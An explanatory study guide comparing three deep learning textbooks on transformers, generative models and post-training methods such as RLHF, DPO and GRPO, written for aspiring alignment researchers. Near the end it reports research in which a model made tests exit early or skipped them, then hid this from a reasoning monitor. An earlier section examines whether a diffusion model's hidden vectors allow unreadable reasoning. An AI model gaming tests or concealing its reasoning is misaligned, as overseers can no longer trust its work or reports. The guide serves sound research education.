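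- *Grouped-query attention*. Several query heads share one set of keys and values. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values.
- *RMSNorm*. This divides a vector by the square root of its average squared component, without subtracting the mean. Before any learned scaling, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), while layer normalization turns it into (−1, 1).
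- *Gated feedforward layers*. The network computes two hidden vectors from the same input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two component by component. The first vector can therefore switch parts of the second on or off.
- *Mixture of experts*. Each layer has many feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The larger gpt-oss model uses 4 of 128 experts, so only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active for any one token.

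Grouped-query attention reduces the memory needed for *key-value caching*, a way of generating text faster. The program stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so it only has to compute the query, key and value of each new token. This works because the mask stops new tokens from affecting earlier ones. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's cache takes up 4.7 megabytes for each token, or nearly 10 gigabytes for its full context of 2,048 tokens. Sharing each set of keys and values among eight query heads cuts a cache to an eighth of its size.

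*Syllabus · UDL mapping*, the reading list for the university course that uses all three books, lists rotary positions, grouped-query attention and key-value caching among the topics missing from Prince. Prince does touch on two of these. His Problem 12.7 asks what extra computation a new token requires, which is the idea behind caching, and his notes cite the paper that introduced rotary positions but do not name or explain the method. Bishop and Bishop explain that earlier computations can be reused.

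Some of these changes affect the interpretability equations. Rotary positions put a rotation in the middle of the query-key product, so each distance between tokens has a different matrix. Qwen3 also normalizes queries and keys before comparing them, so the product alone no longer determines the score. The output-value product is unaffected because values are not rotated. Query heads that share values still have their own blocks of the output matrix, and their contributions still add up in the residual stream.

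Most of the textbook account therefore still holds, including the scaled dot products, the causal mask, next-token training and adding each part's output to its input. Two details are no longer generally true. Prince gives D/H as the typical size of a query or key, where D is the size of the residual stream and H is the number of heads. In gpt-oss, 64 heads of size 64 add up to 4,096, while the residual stream has 2,880 dimensions. Both books also say that a head's attention weights sum to one. In gpt-oss, the softmax has an extra learned term in its denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one and a head can give every token a weight near zero.

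Transformer designs keep changing. Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses a form of linear attention instead of softmax attention in three quarters of its layers. The computation for linear attention grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of the length. Prince's Problem 12.10 introduces the basic idea. It helps to read a newer model's configuration file before working with the model, since the file usually lists the numbers of query heads, key-value heads and experts.

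## Learning generative models from each book

A transformer that predicts the next token is a *generative model* because it defines a probability distribution over texts, from which a program can draw new ones. Most of the generative chapters in the three books cover other designs, many of them built for images. These chapters take up about 105 pages in Prince and 180 in Bishop and Bishop, and the third part of Goodfellow leads up to its own. A learner who cares mainly about language models has to decide how much of this to read now.

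### Language models and KL divergence

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, by the chain rule of probability. For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability is 0.1. Models that work this way are called *autoregressive*. They give exact probabilities, and sampling from them is simple but has to be done one token at a time.

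Prince introduces language models as generative models in section 12.7, and a footnote in chapter 14 refers back to them. His next four chapters are all about models that, unlike standard language models, have *latent variables*, which are hidden quantities that help produce the data.

The loss of a language model also has a meaning that carries over to the other designs. Suppose two tokens are equally likely after some phrase, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average loss is −½ log 0.8 − ½ log 0.2 = 0.916. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.693, because nobody can predict a fair coin. The difference, 0.223, is the *KL divergence* from the true distribution p to the model's distribution q:

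KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and positive otherwise. The order matters, since swapping p and q here gives 0.193. Training a language model on text minimizes the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's.

### What each book covers

Beigy (2024), in *Diffusion Models*, sorts generative models by whether they give exact, approximate, unnormalized or no probabilities. The table uses the same division.

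| Family | Probability of an example | Goodfellow and colleagues | Prince | Bishop and Bishop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | Exact | Sections 20.10.7 to 20.10.10 | Chapter 12 | Chapter 12 |
| Normalizing flows | Exact | An early method, briefly, in chapter 13 | Chapter 16 | Chapter 18 |
| Variational autoencoders | Lower bound | Section 20.10.3 | Chapter 17 | Section 19.2 |
| Diffusion models | Lower bound | A short description in section 20.13 | Chapter 18 | Chapter 20 |
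| Energy-based models | Known up to a constant | Chapters 16, 18 and 20 | Omitted | Section 14.3 |
| Generative adversarial networks | None | Section 20.10.4 | Chapter 15 | Chapter 17 |

Goodfellow's book requires the most knowledge of probability. Its last chapter builds on four earlier chapters on graphical models, Monte Carlo methods, partition functions and approximate inference. Prince's chapters 15 to 18 require less, but he covers the background only in a short appendix. Bishop and Bishop teach more of it, with 104 pages on sampling and latent variables before their first deep generative model. The evidence lower bound, the main mathematical tool in this part of the field, has its own heading in three of their chapters.

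### The evidence lower bound, derived once

Let x be an observation and z a hidden variable. The probability of x is a sum over everything z could be:

p(x) = Σ p(x | z) p(z)

With many hidden variables, this sum has far too many terms to compute. The way round it is to choose a simpler distribution q(z), a guess at which hidden values produced x. For any z, the definition of conditional probability gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x). Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z), gives

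log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / p(z | x)]

The left side does not depend on z, so averaging both sides over q leaves it unchanged:

log p(x) = Σ q(z) log [p(x, z) / q(z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term on the right is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x). The two are equal only when the guess matches the *posterior* p(z | x), the true distribution of z given the observation.

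For example, let z be a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The observation has probability 0.8 if z is 1 and 0.2 if z is 0. Then p(x) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. The posterior probability that z is 1 is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. With an even guess, the ELBO is

0.5 log(0.4 / 0.5) + 0.5 log(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.916

The gap of 0.223 is the KL divergence from the guess to the posterior. It matches the number in the token example because both compare an even split with 0.8 and 0.2. Better guesses close the gap:

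| Guessed probability that z = 1 | ELBO | KL to posterior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.223 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.721 | 0.028 | −0.693 |
| 0.8 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

Prince derives the bound differently, using Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. He shows later, in section 17.4.1, that the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is a KL divergence. That section is worth reading first because it explains both why the bound holds and why it is useful.

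### Variational autoencoders and sampling

The ELBO can also be split into

ELBO = Σ q(z) log p(x | z) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

For the best guess in the example, this is −0.500 − 0.193 = −0.693. The first term is higher when the guess favors hidden values that explain the observation. The second lowers the total as the guess moves away from p(z), the distribution of z before observing x.

A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, computes this version with two networks. An encoder takes x and outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian approximation to the distribution of z given x. A decoder takes a sample z from that Gaussian and outputs a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO.

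Gradients cannot pass through an ordinary random draw, so the program uses the *reparameterization trick*, drawing ε from a standard Gaussian and computing z = μ + σε. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, z is 0.8, and its derivative with respect to σ is −0.4.

The trick doesn't work for tokens, because a choice between tokens jumps instead of changing smoothly. Prince puts the usual alternative in Problem 17.5:

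∂/∂φ E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∂ log p(x) / ∂φ]

Suppose a model picks token A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), and A earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. The expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to φ is p(1 − p), or 0.16 when p is 0.8. The *REINFORCE* formula gives 0.2 each time A comes up and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.16. Many of the algorithms that train language models by reinforcement learning are based on this method, so the problem may be the most useful page of the chapter for a future alignment researcher. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2026) lists the method in section 20.9 of the 2016 book. It is a convenient summary of that long chapter, but it mixes in later material, such as an improved GAN loss from 2017.

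The VAE chapter also introduces *importance sampling*, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. For example, a program can use flips of a fair coin to estimate an average for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, by multiplying the value for each heads by 1.6 and the value for each tails by 0.4. Reinforcement learning uses the same correction when a slightly older version of the model wrote the answers.

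### Boltzmann machines and the partition function

Goodfellow and colleagues begin *Deep Generative Models*, their chapter 20, with *Boltzmann machines*. These are *energy-based models*, which give each possible example an energy E(x) and make low-energy examples more probable:

P(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the *partition function*, the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible examples. For two units that are each 0 or 1, with energy −x₁x₂, three of the four states have energy 0 and contribute 1 each, while (1, 1) contributes e, about 2.718. Z is therefore about 5.718, and the probability that both units are on is about 0.475. With 100 units, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms.

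Conditional probabilities are much easier to compute because Z cancels. If x₂ is 1, the probability that x₁ is 1 is e/(1 + e), or 0.731. *Gibbs sampling* therefore repeatedly redraws some units given the rest. In a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, visible units connect only to hidden ones, so a program can redraw a whole layer at once. Training still needs these samples because each update lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of examples the model produces.

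Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that deep belief networks, which stack restricted Boltzmann machines, were already rarely used. Learners can skip the many variants of these machines, but the energy formula is still useful. A language model's softmax has the same form, and its normalizing constant Z is easy to compute because it sums over the vocabulary. Z becomes intractable again when the sum runs over all possible answers, as in the optimal solution to reward training with a KL penalty.

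Prince doesn't cover energy-based models. Bishop and Bishop cover them in about five pages (section 14.3), which also explain *Langevin dynamics*, a way to sample by taking small, noisy steps towards higher probability.

### Adversarial networks and flows

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, trains a generator against a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. If the real density at some point is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, the best possible discriminator gives a probability of 0.75 that an example there is real. The goal of training is to make the two densities match, which would make this probability 0.5 everywhere.

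GANs produce sharp images but no probabilities, and they are hard to train. The generator may produce only a few convincing examples and leave out the rest of the data. The gradient can also vanish when real and generated examples don't overlap, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the distance that the GAN loss measures, is then a constant log 2 (about 0.693), however far apart the two distributions are. Prince is right that the gradient vanishes, but he mistakenly says the divergence is infinite.

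A *normalizing flow* turns simple noise into data with an invertible function, so it can give exact probability densities. If x = 2z and z is a standard Gaussian, the function doubles the distribution's width and halves its height, so the density at zero falls from 0.399 to 0.199. In higher dimensions, the density is divided by the absolute value of the determinant of the function's Jacobian. Every layer has to be invertible and have a determinant that is quick to compute, which limits which networks can be used.

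### Diffusion: adding noise and predicting it

A *diffusion model* gradually turns data into noise and trains a network to undo the damage. In Prince's notation, each step of the *forward process* shrinks the current value slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

zₜ = √(1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁ + √βₜ εₜ

where z₀ is the data point x. Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so a program can jump straight to any step:

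zₜ = √αₜ x + √(1 − αₜ) ε

Here αₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. Many papers write ᾱₜ for this product and use αₜ for a single factor.

One of Prince's figures starts from x = 2 with β = 0.03 at every step. After 20 steps, α is 0.544, so z has mean 1.47 and variance 0.46. After 100 steps the mean is still 0.44, so z still depends slightly on x. A real model needs more steps or stronger noise to get close to a standard Gaussian.

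The network then learns to predict the noise. Suppose ε is 0.5 at step 20, so z is 1.81. If the network receives z and the step number and predicts 0.3, its loss is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Removing the predicted noise would give an estimate of 2.18 for the original value of 2. To generate an example, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times. At each step, it removes part of the predicted noise and usually adds a little fresh noise.

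This simple loss comes from the ELBO. A diffusion model is a VAE with many layers of latent variables and a fixed encoder. Its ELBO contains a KL divergence between two Gaussians for each step, which reduces to a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. In practice researchers drop the weights. With β = 0.03 throughout and the same variance at every reverse step, the ELBO gives the first step about 32 times the weight of the hundredth, so the simple loss puts far more emphasis on very noisy inputs than the ELBO does. Prince works through the whole derivation, and his notebooks run a diffusion model on one-dimensional data.

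### What Bishop and Bishop add on scores and guidance

The University of Edinburgh's *Diffusion models II* (2026) belongs to a course that presents diffusion as a deep VAE, a score-based model and a continuous-time process. Prince develops only the VAE view and covers the other two only in his notes. Bishop and Bishop also have a full section on score matching, which ends with stochastic differential equations.

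The *score* is the gradient of log p(z) with respect to z, and it points towards more probable values. For an energy-based model, the score is the negative gradient of the energy, because the normalizing constant Z doesn't depend on z and so has zero gradient. The University of Maryland's *From Continuous Flows to Score Matching* includes explaining this among its learning objectives.

For a noisy example made from a known x, the score is

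−ε / √(1 − αₜ)

In the example above, the score is −0.5 / 0.675 = −0.74, which points back towards the mean of 1.47. A network that predicts noise therefore also estimates the score, up to a known factor. This links diffusion to energy-based models and Langevin dynamics, and it is the main thing missing from Prince's chapter. The name "score" causes some confusion because REINFORCE is also called the score function estimator, but its gradient is with respect to the model's parameters rather than the data.

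*Guidance* steers generation towards a condition c, such as a caption. Both books cover the two main types, and the score makes the algebra short. By Bayes' theorem,

∇ log p(z | c) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(c | z)

*Classifier guidance* gets the last term from a separate classifier and often multiplies it by a number λ. *Classifier-free guidance* replaces that term with the difference between a conditional and an unconditional score, which gives

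λ ∇ log p(z | c) + (1 − λ) ∇ log p(z)

If the conditional score is 0.5, the unconditional score is 0.2 and λ is 3, the guided score is 1.1, well above the conditional score. Bayes' theorem justifies only λ = 1. Lecturers at MIT (2026) tell students that the main justification for stronger guidance is that it works well in practice. Prince covers both methods in about a page, explaining the idea but omitting the derivation.

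Newer papers often use *flow matching*, which trains a network to predict the direction from noise to data. Neither book has a section on it, but the section on continuous flows in Bishop and Bishop is a good place to start. According to the same MIT lecture, flow matching is equivalent to diffusion when the noise is Gaussian, but papers on the two methods use opposite directions for time.

### Text diffusion as a test case

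Diffusion would be hard to skip if language models were moving to it. Several text-diffusion models appeared in 2025, including LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model by Nie and colleagues. It is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, without any Gaussian noise. Its training loss is the sum of the usual log losses on the hidden tokens, divided by t, the probability of hiding each token. If t is 0.5 and the model gives two hidden tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.693 + 1.386) / 0.5 = 4.16. On average, this loss is the negative of an ELBO.

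Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that it starts from a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them at every step. It keeps the tokens whose predictions are most certain and replaces the others with new random ones. It also passes a vector for each position to the next step, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their predicted probabilities. It usually needs 12 to 16 steps, and longer answers take several canvases, each conditioned on the earlier ones. The chain rule therefore still applies, but between canvases instead of tokens.

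Safety researchers worry about those vectors because a model could use them to reason in a form that nobody can read. Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation between readable states. Compared with Gemma 4, the ordinary language model with the same base network, the chain is up to 28.6 times as long if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they count as readable. To find out which assumption was fairer, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 0.03 in each vector, and scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled tokens at the same or a nearby position in the final text.

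The model does some things that ordinary language models don't. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning, it initially favoured 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. Another task was to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" in place of every final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the final text did not show a step that the calculation needed.

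Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor overall as Gemma 4. But their monitoring tests used answers spread over many canvases, where the model behaves more like an ordinary one. They also warn that differently trained models could be much less readable.

A reader needs little of the books' diffusion chapters to follow this work. Attention, softmax, embeddings and entropy matter most, and Engels and colleagues describe the network as mostly a standard transformer. It helps to understand repeated denoising, but Gaussian kernels and noise-prediction losses hardly come up.

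### What to postpone

GANs and flows take up 51 pages in Prince and 30 in Bishop and Bishop. A learner interested in language models can postpone nearly all of these pages, because both methods suit continuous data such as pixels better than tokens, and today's main language models use neither. A little reading about GANs is still useful because a generator that fools a weak discriminator resembles a language model that exploits a flawed reward model. The comparison is imperfect, since a GAN's discriminator keeps learning while a reward model often stays fixed. The first three pages of Prince's chapter 15 give enough background to understand it.

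The shared probability theory is harder to skip, because KL divergence, sampling and unnormalized distributions appear throughout the alignment literature, often without explanation. Sections 17.1 to 17.7 of Prince teach the ELBO and sampling in 13 pages, and Problem 17.5 and the page on importance sampling are worth reading alongside them. Section 14.3 of Bishop and Bishop covers energy-based models, which those sections leave out. Readers can start using *sparse autoencoders*, a common interpretability tool, without learning the ELBO, because they usually have no probability model, despite sharing a name with VAEs.

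For diffusion, the overview in Prince's section 18.1 and the formula for jumping to step t are enough at first. Readers who plan to study image or video models should read his whole chapter and then Bishop and Bishop's section 20.3. Those interested in text diffusion should go from the overview to recent papers, because Prince covers discrete data only through citations in his notes.

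## What alignment work needs that the books leave out

A transformer trained only to predict the next token will continue a question but won't necessarily answer it. A tutorial from RBC Borealis on training language models gives the example of a model continuing from "Who was the first man on the moon?" The model might give the right answer, but it might also add more quiz questions or start a story about an exam, since the internet contains all of these. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with *post-training*, further training that shapes how it behaves. Much alignment research is about what post-training does to a model and how it goes wrong, but the three textbooks have very little on post-training.

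### What each book covers

Goodfellow and colleagues say reinforcement learning is beyond the scope of their book, and Bishop and Bishop have no chapter on it. In section 12.3.5, on large language models, Bishop and Bishop mention that developers use human evaluations of a model's outputs to improve it. They name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) as one method and say it helped make ChatGPT easy to talk to, but they do not explain how it works.

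The same section does explain *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a way to fine-tune that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Prince does not mention human feedback in his account of GPT-3 in chapter 12. He covers it in two paragraphs of the notes to chapter 19, which describe the three stages behind InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT:

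1. Developers fine-tune the model on prompts with answers that people have written.
2. People say which of several model answers they prefer, and a second transformer, the *reward model*, learns from these choices to give each answer a score.
3. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update, trains the first model to earn high scores.

The summary is accurate but leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model, which does much to keep the third stage under control.

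The course reading list *Syllabus · UDL mapping* independently lists scaling laws, LoRA, RLHF, direct preference optimization and interpretability among the topics missing from Prince's book. It slightly overstates the gaps. The book has two paragraphs on RLHF, and chapter 10 briefly covers object detection and segmentation, which the list also counts as missing.

| | Goodfellow and colleagues | Prince | Bishop and Bishop |
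|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Out of scope | Chapter 19 | No chapter |
| RLHF | No | Two paragraphs in the notes to chapter 19 | A brief mention in section 12.3.5 |
| KL penalty towards the original model | No | No | No |
| Direct preference optimization | No | No | No |
| LoRA | No | No | Section 12.3.5 |
| Scaling laws | No | No formula | The general idea, in words |
| Sparse autoencoders | Section 14.2.1 | No | Section 19.1.3 |
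| Value alignment | No | Section 21.1 | No |

### Prince's section on value alignment

In about six pages, Section 21.1 covers *value alignment*, which Prince and his co-author LaCroix define as making sure that the objectives of AI systems match those of humanity. They distinguish two kinds of failure. An *outer alignment* problem is a mismatch between the loss and what people want. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may draw many games instead of winning them. An *inner alignment* problem is behaviour that departs from the intended objective even though the loss is right, perhaps because the training data were unrepresentative. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin fits this description.

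Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in 2019, meant something narrower by inner alignment. They were concerned with a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the training objective. Prince and LaCroix leave this idea out, so a reader who moves on to the alignment literature will find the term used differently.

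The section also separates the technical problem of building values into a model from the question of which values to choose. It compares AI systems to employees or agents in economics, where problems arise when objectives are badly chosen or one side knows more than the other. The remaining pages discuss fairness, whether machines can be moral agents, and transparency. The main technical method they cover for explaining a model's decisions is LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Unlike mechanistic interpretability, LIME does not examine the network's internal computations.

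These pages are worth an hour for the vocabulary. Problem 21.2, on how Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") applies to loss functions, is a good introduction to RLHF. But the section includes no method for measuring whether a language model is misaligned or for making it less so.

### The useful part of chapter 19

Chapter 19 is a reasonable start, though Prince himself calls it "necessarily superficial." Someone interested in language models needs only sections 19.1 and 19.5 at first. The chapter's examples are about a penguin on slippery ice, but the terms also apply to language models. The *state* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an *action* is the next token, and the *policy* is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. The reward usually arrives only after the last token, so the training algorithm has to determine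 which of perhaps a thousand tokens contributed to it.

Section 19.5 derives the REINFORCE method for whole sequences and then adds a *baseline*, a number subtracted from every reward to reduce noise. Suppose a model picks answer A or B with equal probability, where A earns 11 and B earns 10. With the one-parameter model from the earlier REINFORCE example, the gradient estimate is 5.5 when A comes up and −5 when B does. The average is 0.25, which is correct, but each single estimate is far from it. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimate is 0.25 every time.

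Two errors in the August 2024 PDF could mislead readers who code the method. The text introducing baselines reverses the subtraction, although the equation below it is right. In equation 19.32, the sum of future rewards starts one step too late, so it leaves out the reward that immediately follows the action. Equation 19.31 has the correct range.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Training on human-written answers works well but has limits. RBC Borealis points out that good answers are expensive to write, that a request for a story has no single correct response, and that training on good answers does not directly discourage bad ones. Comparing two answers takes much less work than writing one.

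The reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It is often a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single score r. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If answer 1 scores 1 and answer 2 scores 0, the predicted probability that a person chooses answer 1 is 0.731. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This is 0.313 if they chose answer 1 and 1.313 if they chose answer 2. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. If people rank four answers instead of two, each ranking provides six pairs.

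### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

A model trained only to maximize reward would learn to always give the highest-scoring answer. The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, so it may give its highest scores to strange text that no person would like. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model, usually the one from the first stage.

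For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability for answer y, π(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where KL is the divergence from the previous section and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and using r = β log exp(r/β) gives

J = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

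The expression π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, but it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into J leaves

J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. The argument has the same form as the one for the ELBO, with π₀ as the prior and π* as the posterior.

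Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The better answer's weight is 0.5 × e² = 3.69 and the other's is 0.5, so the better answer's probability rises to 88% and J is 0.717. Leaving the model unchanged would give a J of 0.5. Always choosing the better answer would give 0.653, because going from 88% to 100% adds more to the penalty than to the reward.

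The result depends on the starting probability as well as on β:

| β | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, training mostly shifts probability among things the model already did fairly often. This matters to alignment researchers because a rare bad behaviour with a low reward becomes rarer but never disappears.

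Prince comes closest to this formula in Problem 19.4, on the *Boltzmann policy*, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is an action's expected return. The formula reduces to this policy when the original model gives all actions equal probability. His notes also mention a KL penalty in two methods related to PPO. That penalty compares the policy before and after an update, so it keeps each update small, but many updates can still move the policy far from the original model.

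Z is intractable, so PPO can only move the model towards π*, and training usually stops well before it gets there.

### What happens when the reward is wrong

The formula also shows how a small flaw in the reward model can come to determine most of the trained model's answers. Suppose ordinary answers have a reward of 1, but one answer in a million exploits a flaw and gets 10. At β = 1, that answer's share in π* is 0.8%. Halving the penalty to β = 0.5 raises its share to 98.5%.

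In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models delayed the fall. In their reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty gave no better gold score than training without the penalty and stopping at the same distance from the original model. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. A gold model differs from a human rater because its judgments are consistent and it has its own blind spots.

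### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues noticed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the formula for π* can be turned around to give the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z

Any policy can therefore stand for a reward model, the one for which it would be optimal. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for a pair with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂ is

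L = −log σ(β log [π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) minimizes this loss by ordinary gradient descent, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

We can check this with the earlier numbers. Before training, π equals π₀ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If the preferred answer then rises from 50% to 88% and the other falls to 12%, the difference inside σ is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12), or about 1. That matches the gap between the original rewards of 1 and 0, and the loss falls to about 0.313.

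DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, and RBC Borealis reports evidence that it gives better results in dialogue and summarization. That evidence is early, and DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 50% to 40%, the rejected one falls from 40% to 10%, and all other answers rise from 10% to 50%. With β = 0.5, the loss still improves from 0.693 to 0.444, although the model now gives the preferred answer less often. The data doesn't show whether those other answers are any good, whereas PPO would have sampled and scored some of them.

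Another problem appears when people always prefer the same answer of a pair. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model trained on the same pairs would also push the two answers' scores apart without limit, but developers can stop its training early and check it before using it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

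For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the reward model. The program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made it widely known.

DeepSeek's algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.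 A reader who understands Prince's section on baselines already knows most of this.

A checker does not have a reward model's learned errors, so training can run for much longer before the reward stops being useful. But a model can still satisfy the checker without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases at OpenAI. During training on programming tasks, a model learned to make the tests exit early or to skip them, and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to do so. A second model that read the reasoning caught many of these cases. When the researchers penalized suspicious-looking reasoning, the model sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

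### Scaling laws

Scaling laws predict how a language model's loss falls as developers add parameters and data. In the introduction to their chapter on transformers, Bishop and Bishop state the general idea that larger models with more data do better even without changes to the design. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

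L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, doubling N cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the third by 22%.

GPT-3 makes a useful example. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives

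1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132 ≈ 2.01

The third term is more than twice the second, which suggests that the model was too large for its data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a model with 50 billion parameters could train on 1.05 trillion tokens for the same cost. Its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.092 + 0.084 ≈ 1.99

The smaller model does slightly better and takes much less compute to run. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is the usual rule of thumb from the 2022 paper. The constants printed in that paper imply a ratio of nearly 90 at this budget, which was one reason for the refit. Many developers now train far past either ratio to make small models perform well. The Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

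The constants apply to one dataset, one tokenizer and one training recipe, so these losses are not measurements of GPT-3. The bigger limitation for alignment is that the formula predicts only average loss. You can't tell from a drop from 2.01 to 1.99 whether a model has become better at deceiving people or noticing that it is being tested.

### Sparse autoencoders, old and new

An autoencoder turns an input x into a code h and then tries to reconstruct x from h. *Autoencoders*, chapter 14 of the 2016 book, covers *overcomplete* autoencoders, whose code has more components than the input. Such a network could simply copy its input, so a *sparse autoencoder* adds a penalty on the code:

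loss = reconstruction error + λ Σ |hᵢ|

Bishop and Bishop give the same penalty in section 19.1.3. In both books the input is ordinary data, such as an image. *Autoencoders* describes the usual purpose as finding features for another task, such as classification.

Interpretability researchers use almost the same equation, but their x is a vector of activations inside a trained language model, often from the residual stream. They hope each component of h will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as references to a particular city. It makes sense for h to have many more components than x, because networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions.

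For example, suppose the activation is (2, 2) and the decoder has three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). The codes (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2.83) both reconstruct the activation exactly. The penalty is 4λ for the first and 2.83λ for the second, so training favours the second. If the reconstruction term is the squared error and λ = 0.1, the best value for the third component is 2.78 rather than 2.83, because the penalty also pulls large components towards zero. Many newer versions avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest components or by using a threshold.

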